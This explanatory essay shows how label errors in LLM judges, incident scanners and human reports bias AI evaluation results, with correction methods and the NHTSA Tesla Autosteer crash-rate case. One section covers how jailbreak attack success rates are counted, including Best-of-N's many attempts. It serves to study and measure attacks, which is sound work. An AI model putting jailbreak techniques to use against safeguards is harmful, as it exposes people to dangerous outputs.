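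*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a simple way to see when label errors reverse the order of two systems. Subtracting the true failure rate from the measured rate gives each system's signed error, here +3.4 points for agent A and −2.8 points for agent B. The error in the comparison is the difference between the two, 6.2 points. The order reverses because this error is larger than the true gap of four points.

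When incidents are rare, small differences in specificity matter as much as large differences in sensitivity. At a prevalence of 5 percent, lowering sensitivity from 80 to 40 percent reduces the measured rate by 2 points, and lowering specificity from 95 to 93 percent raises it by 1.9 points. An analyst who has checked only how many incidents the scanner misses in each group could therefore overlook a larger error from false positives.

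An automatic judge can be equally accurate on two AI systems and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half of the time. The judge labels 80 percent of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76 percent and a specificity of 84 percent on the first system, and 90 and 70 percent on the second.

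### Where unequal errors come from

Long logs probably make language-model judges miss more successes. AgentRewardBench contains transcripts of agents using websites, which experts have labelled as successes or failures. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three language-model judges on this data. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successes in the shortest third of the transcripts, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, and they warn that length may not be the only cause. For instance, tasks that take agents more steps may also be harder to judge.

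Some judges misread one system more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team whose judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Eiras and colleagues found that a system's writing style alone can also mislead a judge.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it labels. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

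People who write incident reports also differ in the share of incidents they report. Suppose two warehouses run the same number of robots for the same time. Staff report 40 of 50 collisions in the first warehouse and 28 of 70 in the second. A manager who compares the reports will send safety inspectors to the first warehouse, although the second has more collisions. If the manager then persuades staff in the second warehouse to report 60 percent of collisions instead of 40 percent, the reported number will rise by half even if the number of collisions stays the same.

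### What happens in real comparisons

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested how well language-model judges can tell whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one, a decision developers often face. The study used 35 versions of a simple coding agent, which had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Automatic tests had already established which fixes worked. Three judges read the fixes without seeing the test results and labelled each one a success or a failure.

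The judges' rankings of the 35 versions were similar to the tests' ranking, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. However, the judges often accepted fixes that had failed the tests, at rates that varied by agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted from 7.5 to 95 percent of an agent's failed fixes, although the figures are rough for agents with few failures. On the same tasks, judges were more likely to accept a failed fix from a better agent, perhaps because it looks more convincing. An upgrade can therefore look like a larger improvement than it is.

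Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. On average, the judges overstated the new version's advantage by 2.8 percentage points. In eight comparisons, the improvement was statistically clear according to a judge but not according to the tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was replaced by a high-effort successor, the difference on the tests was −0.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −5.2 to 4.4. The gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals were above zero.

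The new version also did somewhat better on the tests in six of these eight cases, so the upgrades weren't necessarily useless. In three other comparisons, a judge missed an improvement that the tests established. Li also simulated a judge whose errors did not depend on the agent, and it disagreed with the tests even more often, in about a third of the comparisons. Li found better evidence of differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons, which showed a distortion that equal error rates would be unlikely to produce. With the simulated judge, only about 1 percent of comparisons showed such a distortion.

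In a separate test with two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the test's scoring ignored. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the rubric counts that habit as a failure.

Crayton studied comparisons between prompts instead of agents. Six language models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled the replies that made unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 replies, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across the six kinds of prompt. With only 48 replies for each kind, some of that range is probably chance.

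Crayton then compared the same 300 cases under different prompts. With the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8, so there may have been no effect. In another comparison the effect fell from 11.3 to 7.0 points, and in a third it barely changed. The reference labels came from another language model, not people, so they may contain errors too. A further model also gave 2.3 points for the first comparison.

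A judge can also rank items correctly but misjudge the size of the differences between them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person and a language model rated 20 pairs of code samples, each before and after an AI system had made the code easier to read. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the model's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the person's. The size of the gap matters to anyone deciding whether the improvement is worth paying for, but with one human rater and 20 pairs it is hard to tell whose ratings were more accurate.

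### Detector scores when incidents go unreported

People often score detectors against incident reports, which are incomplete. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 runs contain an incident and people have reported 60 of these incidents. A broad detector finds 90 of the incidents and raises ten false alarms. A narrow detector finds the 60 reported incidents and nothing else. If the broad detector finds reported and unreported incidents equally well, 54 of the 90 it finds will have been reported.

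| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 60 |
| Real incidents found | 90 | 60 |
| Reported incidents found | 54 | 60 |
| True precision | 90% | 100% |
| True sensitivity (recall) | 90% | 60% |
| Precision against the reports | 54% | 100% |
| Recall against the reports | 90% | 100% |

When scored against the reports, the narrow detector gets a perfect score although it misses 40 incidents. The broad detector finds 36 of those 40, but each one counts as a false alarm. Even a detector that found all 100 incidents with no false alarms would have a measured precision of only 60 percent. These distortions occur even though 99.6 percent of the labels are correct (40 of the 10,000 are wrong).

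Unreported incidents don't always reverse the detectors' ranking. If the narrow detector had found 60 incidents and been equally likely to find reported and unreported ones, about 36 of them would be on the list, and its measured precision and recall would both be 60 percent. Its F1 would be 0.60, compared with 0.675 for the broad detector, so the better detector would rank first.

The ranking reverses in the table because the narrow detector detects the same incidents that people report. This overlap is quite likely if the detector was trained on earlier reports. In the warehouse, staff might report a collision only when a box falls, and a detector trained on their reports would learn to recognise falling boxes. It would then appear to work when checked against new reports from the same staff.

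The same problem would affect anyone who scored a crash detector against Tesla's radio data. That data mostly covers crashes with an airbag deployment, so a detector that found every police-reported crash would have a measured precision of only about 18 percent. Tuning the detector to raise that figure would make it miss crashes in which no airbag deployed.

### Attack success rates checked against human labels

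Researchers test a language model's safety with attacks, which are ways of getting it to comply with requests it should refuse. They usually publish an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an automatic judge counts the attack as successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares such judges with human labels.

The team drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard test set, and tried five attacks on four openly available models. The StrongREJECT judge screened the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and the team counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The ratings depended on whether the model had complied, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful. The team reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the harmful-or-harmless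 decisions.

Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged in the sample, people considered only 1,437 (22 percent) harmful, so about four in five flags were false alarms. The paper's percentages for harmful and harmless replies are swapped, but its counts and its chart of ratings fit this reading.

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. HarmBench's own judge was right 45 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to requests with no special wording, and 58 percent of the time on the larger Gemma model's replies to the same kind of request. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

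The coin-flip comparison applies to difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already removed the replies it rated harmless, including most of the plain refusals. Results look much better on a less selective sample. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. A dedicated safety classifier found 97.4 percent of the harmful replies, and 83.5 percent of its flags were correct.

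False alarms do the most damage when an attack has many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and normally counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. If all n replies are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

chance of a false success = 1 − specificityⁿ

A judge with a specificity of 99.9 percent has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly labelling a harmless reply as harmful. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 63 percent over 1,000 harmless replies and almost 100 percent over 10,000. The same judge can therefore be reliable for an attack with one attempt but unreliable for Best-of-N, which samples many replies and counts the attack as successful if any of them is labelled harmful.

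Repeated attempts would raise an attack's success rate even if the judge made no errors. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. There were 392 replies per request to choose from for the first attack and one for the second. A model that complies with a request only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of complying at least once in 392 attempts.

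*Coin Flip* adjusts for false alarms by multiplying each attack's measured success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this adjustment and the lowest after it. In a hypothetical example, an attack with a measured rate of 90 percent and a precision of 20 percent has an adjusted rate of 18 percent, while an attack with a measured rate of 50 percent and a precision of 60 percent has an adjusted rate of 30 percent.

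The order of the attacks changed in the team's own experiment, which is a good reason to distrust published rankings led by attacks with many attempts. The team ran the attacks itself and did not relabel the outputs from earlier papers, so its work did not directly change any published success rate or show how far any particular published figure is wrong.

The adjustment also leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed. Multiplying a measured rate by precision gives prevalence × sensitivity, which is lower than the true rate unless the judge finds every harmful reply. Since people labelled only the flagged replies, the judge's sensitivity is unknown. If the judge misses a larger share of one attack's successes than of another's, the adjusted ranking can still be wrong.

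The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 20 percent, one flagged reply is probably a false alarm, but if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. However, replies to the same request often resemble each other, so a judge that is wrong about one may well be wrong about all ten.

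## Correcting a result for label error

A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests allows for missed incidents as well as false alarms. It reverses the equation that turns a true rate into a measured one:

estimated rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a scanner flags 165 of an agent's 1,000 runs, or 16.5 percent. On transcripts with reference labels, it caught 21 of 30 incidents, a sensitivity of 0.70, and passed 252 of 300 harmless transcripts, a specificity of 0.84. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated incident rate of (0.165 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.54, or about 0.9 percent, so nearly all the flags are probably false alarms.

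The formula can give impossible answers. If the scanner had flagged 150 runs, the estimate would have been −1.9 percent, which analysts would report as zero. If the scanner performs at chance, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

All three inputs are estimates. Lee and colleagues give a standard error that allows for this:

standard error = √[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/n₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)

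Here m is the measured rate, n the number of runs, r the estimated rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The validation sample (the transcripts with reference labels) contains n₀ harmless transcripts and n₁ incidents.

| Source of uncertainty | Term under the root | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, from 1,000 runs | 0.000138 | 24% |
| Specificity, from 300 harmless transcripts | 0.000440 | 76% |
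| Sensitivity, from 30 incidents | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

The terms add up to 0.000578. Taking the square root and dividing by 0.54 gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, five times the estimate. The usual 95 percent interval runs from −7.8 to 9.7 percent, so the data are consistent with any true rate from zero to nearly 10 percent. Lee and colleagues use a slightly different interval, which adds an imaginary success and failure to each count in the validation sample to work better with small samples. Their interval runs from zero to 9.5 percent.

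Thirty incidents look like the weak point of this validation sample, but adding more of them would achieve nothing.

| Extra data | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| 270 more incidents with reference labels | 4.5 |
| 270 more harmless transcripts with reference labels | 3.6 |
| 9,000 more runs, labelled only by the scanner | 3.9 |
| 2,700 more harmless transcripts with reference labels | 2.5 |
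| The 9,000 runs and the 2,700 harmless transcripts | 1.4 |

The formula multiplies the uncertainty of the sensitivity by r², which is tiny when incidents are rare. At a true rate of 1 percent, people would also have to read about 27,000 random transcripts to find 270 more incidents. But with the same validation sample and a true rate of 30 percent, the sensitivity would be the largest source of uncertainty.

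Lee and colleagues offer a rule for how many transcripts of each kind to read, after a pilot sample of about ten of each. In this example the rule gives 3.7 harmless transcripts for each incident, but minimising the standard error directly gives about 86. The rule assumes a nearly perfect scanner, whose measured rate would be close to the true rate, whereas this scanner's measured rate is 18 times the estimated true rate. The true rate is so uncertain that 86 is not a reliable target either. If the true rate were 10 percent, the best ratio would be about seven. In both cases, most of the transcripts read should be harmless ones.

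If people had instead read 330 of this agent's runs at random and found three incidents, their estimate would also be 0.9 percent, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.6 percent. This would have taken the same amount of reading as the validation sample and given a much more precise estimate. The correction is worth its extra uncertainty mainly when the reference labels already exist and can be used for many agents.

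Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a scanner's labels gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. If the scanner can label unlimited runs and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent for correction to do better when the true rate is 50 percent. By the same formula, both must exceed 99 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers, was good enough to beat human labels.

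### Prediction-powered inference

When people can read a random part of the dataset they want to measure, they can estimate the scanner's average error directly, without separating it into sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract that error from the rate in the much larger set of automated labels:

estimated rate = share flagged in the unread runs − (share flagged in the read runs − share of read runs with an incident)

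Say the scanner flags 2,190 of 10,000 unread runs, or 21.9 percent. People read another 500 runs, chosen at random, and find 50 incidents. The scanner flagged 107 of these 500 runs, 35 with an incident and 72 without. It therefore overstated the rate by 21.4 − 10.0 = 11.4 points, and the estimate is 21.9 − 11.4 = 10.5 percent. The standard error is

standard error = √[ variance of (scanner label − human label) / runs read + variance of scanner label / runs unread ]

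With thousands of unread runs, the last term is small, so the precision depends mainly on how often the scanner and the people disagree. The method works with any scanner because the human labels measure its errors, so a bad scanner only widens the interval.

It can widen it a lot. Here the scanner disagrees with people on 17.4 percent of transcripts, while only 10 percent contain an incident, and the result is less precise than the 500 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the scanner only as much weight as it deserves:

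estimated rate = share of read runs with an incident + λ × (share flagged in the unread runs − share flagged in the read runs)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the scanner from the estimate. In this example, a weight of about 0.28 gives the smallest standard error and an estimate of 10.1 percent. The table compares the methods for this scanner and for a much better one, at a true rate of 10 percent, with 500 runs read and 10,000 unread.

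| Method | Standard error, sensitivity 70%, specificity 84% | Standard error, sensitivity 95%, specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

With the better scanner, PPI++ is about as precise as 1,900 human labels. With the worse one it hardly improves on the 500.

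The table orders the methods by precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena data, using two language-model judges, three pairs of models, and the human votes for a random tenth of each dataset. The 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, out of a possible 100.

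That is a large gain over Rogan–Gladen, but a tenth of each dataset was only 41 to 49 votes, and the standard interval from those votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or nothing. They were poor, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, where random guessing gives 1.

### When the validation sample differs from the data

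Chen and colleagues assume that people read a random sample of the data being measured. Lee and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, object that validation samples are often collected in advance to study the judge's mistakes, and contain a different share of positives from the data that arrives later.

Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate when the validation sample has a different share of incidents from the transcripts being measured, as with the agent that had 165 flags. Its validation sample contained 30 incidents in 330 transcripts, or 9.1 percent, far above the agent's estimated rate. The scanner flagged 69 of the 330, or 20.9 percent, and so overstated the rate by 11.8 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 11.8 points from the agent's flagged rate of 16.5 percent and report 4.7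 percent, five times the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.9 percent. The estimates differ because the scanner's overstatement depends on the mix of transcripts. In a set with 0.9 percent incidents, it overstates the rate by 15.6 points, because more of the transcripts are harmless and can be wrongly flagged.

Lee and colleagues simulated test data in which 50 percent of answers were correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the validation sample from 25 to 75 percent. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range, but prediction-powered inference did not. For the judge they describe, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the bias of prediction-powered inference reaches ten percentage points when the validation share is 25 or 75 percent.

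The claim assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation sample as in the test data. The share of incidents can differ between the two sets, but the judge's chance of flagging an incident must be the same in both, and so must its chance of flagging a harmless run. This is reasonable if the two sets contain the same kinds of incidents and harmless runs in different proportions. It fails in at least four common situations.

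The Rogan–Gladen formula can give a wrong incident rate if the sensitivity and specificity aren't weighted for how people chose the validation transcripts. In the earlier example, people read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others. The unweighted sensitivity and specificity were 97 and 71 percent, and with these values the formula gives an incident rate of −28 percent. With the weighted values, 77 and 96 percent, it gives 7.8 percent, which matches the 78 incidents estimated from the transcripts people read.

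The test data may contain a larger share of difficult transcripts than the data used to validate the scanner. Suppose half of an agent's runs are short, with incidents in 4 percent, and half are long, with incidents in 20 percent. A scanner has a sensitivity of 85 percent on short transcripts and 40 percent on long ones, and a specificity of 95 percent on both, so it flags 10.1 percent of all runs. Analysts who validated it only on short transcripts would correct this to 6.4 percent, although the true rate is 12 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then averaging the results, which gives 4 percent for the short runs, 20 percent for the long ones and 12 percent overall. But analysts must then validate the scanner in every group and guess beforehand which differences matter.

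Changing the judge also breaks the assumption. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. This takes little work to fix, because analysts can run the new judge on the transcripts that people have already labelled.

The worst case is probably when analysts compare two systems but validate the judge on only one and apply the result to the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was right 4.8 points more often. Mistral Large, one of the judges, was poor at marking Qwen's answers and hardly better than chance on Gemma's.

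| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one validation sample for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse, yet its interval still excluded zero by a wide margin. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true value. No correction formula can make the comparison reliable with a judge this poor.

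On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between them, so a careful analyst might have accepted a shared sample. But the shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. Fiedler therefore recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model before comparing them, but doesn't consider a reassuring result enough on its own.

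Fiedler also shows that if analysts use PPI++ with a validation sample from another model, and accept Lee's assumption, the estimate is unbiased only when λ equals 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). PPI++ then becomes Rogan–Gladen, with the same large variance. The dispute is therefore less about formulas than it seems, because the assumption is what protects against a different share of incidents, and any method that relies on it has the same large variance.

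Some versions of prediction-powered inference allow for differences between the labelled and unlabelled samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues covered certain kinds of difference in their original paper, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to cases where the inputs are distributed differently in the two samples, as when a validation sample has too few long transcripts. The analyst has to know in what respect the samples differ to use these versions, so they don't help with a difference that nobody recorded.

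Analysts who can read a random sample of each agent's runs should do that and use PPI++. If they have to reuse labels from elsewhere, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, provided they first check on a few dozen of the new runs that the scanner's error rates haven't changed. A check that small will catch only large changes.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

A company that must show a failure rate below 5 percent needs a yes or no with a known risk of error. Feng and colleagues designed the test in *Noisy but Valid*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, for this purpose. It starts from L′, the limit L after conversion into a measured rate, and lowers it to allow for chance:

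pass mark = L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × se(1 − se)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀ ]

The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of certifying an agent whose failure rate equals the limit. For the scanner with 30 incidents and 300 harmless transcripts in its validation sample, L′ is 18.7 percent and the pass mark for 1,000 runs is 14.8 percent. The agent measured at 16.5 percent doesn't pass, although its estimated rate is below 1 percent.

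Under Feng and colleagues' formula, an agent that never failed but had a measured failure rate of about 16 percent would pass only about 30 percent of the time, when a lucky sample put it below the threshold. With 3,000 harmless transcripts in the validation sample and 10,000 runs, its chance of passing rises to about 94 percent. The same agent would always pass a test that required one careful person to read 59 of its transcripts and find no failure.

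The test guarantees that the risk of certifying an unsafe agent is at most 5 percent plus a remainder, which shrinks as the number of runs and the numbers of incidents and harmless transcripts in the validation sample grow. Feng and colleagues call this control "finite-sample", which somewhat overstates it, because they don't give the size of the remainder for any particular sample. The remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of these counts, so with 30 incidents it may not be negligible. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when the validation sample is extremely small or failures are rare, as serious ones usually are. The guarantee also requires that the validation transcripts come from the same distribution as the runs and that the human labels are correct.

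Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more likely to pass a safe system than a test that uses the human labels alone. With r as the true failure rate, the condition is

(se + sp − 1)² > [ L² × se(1 − se)/r + (1 − L)² × sp(1 − sp)/(1 − r) ] / [ r(1 − r) ]

For a system that fails 20 percent of the time and a limit of 25 percent, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent just qualifies, with a left-hand side of 0.64 and a right-hand side of 0.57. The scanner, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 84 percent, doesn't qualify, because its left-hand side is 0.29 and its right-hand side is 1.00. For an agent that fails 1 percent of the time and a limit of 5 percent, the scanner's right-hand side is about 18, so it can't qualify, since the left-hand side can't exceed 1.

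The experiments used fairly high limits. The simulated one set a limit of 25 percent and used 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. In others, two small language models classified online comments as toxic or not, a larger model judged the results, and the team tried a range of limits. They also used a safety dataset to test Alpaca-7B's answers to requests. All the methods kept wrong certifications to about 5 percent. The new test passed more safe systems than a test using human labels alone when the judge was good, and fewer when it was poor.

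Prediction-powered inference usually passed more safe systems than the new test did. Feng and colleagues accept this loss because their method shows how many failures the judge misses and how many it reports wrongly, which helps in choosing a judge. That is a fair reason to measure sensitivity and specificity, but a company could measure them and still use PPI++ for the decision. The loss comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates, since the new test beat every other method when it was given the exact rates. The team also warns against choosing the judge on the validation sample that the test uses, because the chosen judge will have done well partly by luck, and the risk of certifying an unsafe system will exceed 5 percent.

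### Without a validation sample

Many published rates come with no reference labels, and outsiders often can't obtain the transcripts to make any. They can still put a range of plausible error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula. For a measured rate of 16.5 percent, the corrected rates are:

| Sensitivity | Specificity 85% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
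| 50% | 4.3% | 16.3% | 25.6% | 33.0% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 10.8% | 17.7% | 23.6% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 18.3% |

The scanner flagged 16.5 percent of runs, so apart from sampling error its specificity can't be below 83.5 percent. If it were, the scanner would have flagged more than 16.5 percent of runs even if none contained an incident. The table therefore has no column for 80 percent specificity.

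Someone who believes the sensitivity is between 50 and 90 percent and the specificity between 85 and 95 percent should report a corrected rate of 2 to 26 percent. Allowing for chance variation in the 1,000 runs widens this range to roughly 0 to 31 percent. Averaging the table's cells would be misleading because it treats every combination of sensitivity and specificity as equally likely, which nobody knows to be true.

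The limits on the error rates need a source, such as validation studies of similar scanners on similar transcripts. Even then, the corrected range can be too wide to be useful. Mohl and colleagues measured eight pairs of sensitivity and specificity, for two models and four flaws. Correcting a measured rate of 16.5 percent with those pairs gives estimates of the true rate from 1 to 94 percent. An outsider who gets this result has at least learned that the published rate is almost no guide to the true one, and that a few hundred human labels would be worth paying for.

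When the validation sample is small, limiting how far the judge's error rates can vary can make a single estimate of the failure rate more stable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that jointly best explain the human and automated labels, while keeping the judge's error rates within intervals taken from the validation sample. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30 percent when the data were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. The estimate is biased if the intervals are so narrow that they miss the true error rates, and it improves little if they are too wide. Because the method still reports one number, an outsider who can only guess at the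 judge's error rates is better off publishing the whole range of possible failure rates.

For a comparison, it is often more useful to calculate how different the error rates would have to be to reverse the result. In the earlier example, agent B's measured rate of 9.2 percent made it look safer than agent A, whose true rate was 8 percent. At a specificity of 95 percent, B is actually safer only if the scanner detects more than 57.5 percent of B's incidents. A reader who knows that B's transcripts are much longer can judge whether that is likely.

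The calculation is simpler for incident reports, which contain few false alarms. The warehouse with 28 reported collisions has more collisions than the one with 40 if the share its staff report is less than 70 percent (28/40) of the share reported at the other. The managers may not know these shares, but an inspector who reviewed a few days of camera footage from both buildings could probably tell whether they differ that much.

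## Missing data that changes a result unseen, and the checks that find it

People who reread a sample of transcripts will come across wrong labels, but missing exposure data is harder to notice. If a dataset leaves out some of the miles a car has driven, every row can look normal while the crash rate is too high. NHTSA published a crash rate with this fault in 2017, and outsiders took two years to show it.

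### A 40 percent fall in crashes

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), also compares how often airbags deployed before and after Tesla's cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. For 43,781 cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years, the report finds that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". The "after" rate includes all driving after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.

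Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the finding, and Fortune (2017) reported that it supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives. According to Claims Journal, an insurance news site, Tesla cited the finding in public statements in 2018, once after a driver died in California with Autopilot engaged.

NHTSA's report gave no number of crashes or miles, so outsiders could not check the calculation or work out how much of the fall might be chance. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes how the data analysis firm requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA refused the request in July, on the grounds that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the agency, the government handed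 over the data in November 2018.

The spreadsheet's totals match the published claim. There were 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million), a 39 percent fall in the rate.

### How unknown miles became zero

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied two odometer readings, the last one before the installation and the first one after it. NHTSA counted the miles up to the first reading as "before" and the miles from the second reading to the car's latest one as "after". Suppose a car had readings of 3,000 miles before the installation and 10,000 after it, and a latest reading of 18,000. NHTSA would count 3,000 miles before Autosteer and 8,000 after, and leave out the 7,000 in between. If the reading before the installation was missing, NHTSA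 counted no miles before Autosteer.

The table groups the cars by which readings they had. Rates are airbag deployments per million miles.

| Readings around the installation | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Rate before | Deployments after | Million miles after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 0.76 | 64 | 52.8 | 1.21 |
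| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 1.59 | 45 | 63.2 | 0.71 |
| Only the one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | | 46 | 78.4 | 0.59 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | | 32 | 41.5 | 0.77 |
| Other cases | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | | 5 | −0.1 | |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 1.33 | 192 | 235.9 | 0.81 |

Only 5,714 cars, or 13 percent, have complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

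NHTSA assumed that the cars with neither reading already had Autosteer when Tesla sold them, so all their miles belonged to the "after" period. This was reasonable for most of these cars, but NHTSA also counted three airbag deployments in this group as "before", so the assumption was wrong for at least three cars.

The 14,260 cars with only the later reading distorted the result more. They had been driven an unknown distance before Autosteer was installed. The calculation counted that distance as zero but still included their 15 airbag deployments in the "before" rate. According to a footnote in the 2017 report, about a third of the cars had been driven before the installation, but Quality Control Systems Corp. counted 28,904 such cars, about two-thirds of the fleet. NHTSA had included miles before Autosteer for only 14,639 of them.

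### How far the result could move

The 8,881 cars with a gap between their two readings drove about 59 million miles in those gaps, 2.6 times the 22.7 million that NHTSA counted for them before Autosteer. Each of those miles belongs to either the "before" or the "after" period, and different ways of adding them to the fleet totals give very different results.

| Where the 59 million miles go | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
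|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as NHTSA did | 1.33 | 0.81 | 39% fall |
| All after Autosteer | 1.33 | 0.65 | 51% fall |
| Half before, half after | 0.91 | 0.72 | 21% fall |
| All before Autosteer | 0.70 | 0.81 | 17% rise |

If about 79 percent of these miles came before the installation, the rate did not change at all.

Quality Control Systems Corp. found that most of the gap miles belonged to cars with the fewest counted miles before Autosteer. It concludes that NHTSA undercounted the "before" miles considerably, and more severely than the "after" miles. Splitting the gap miles evenly between "before" and "after" would be a natural guess if Tesla had installed Autosteer at a random point in each gap.

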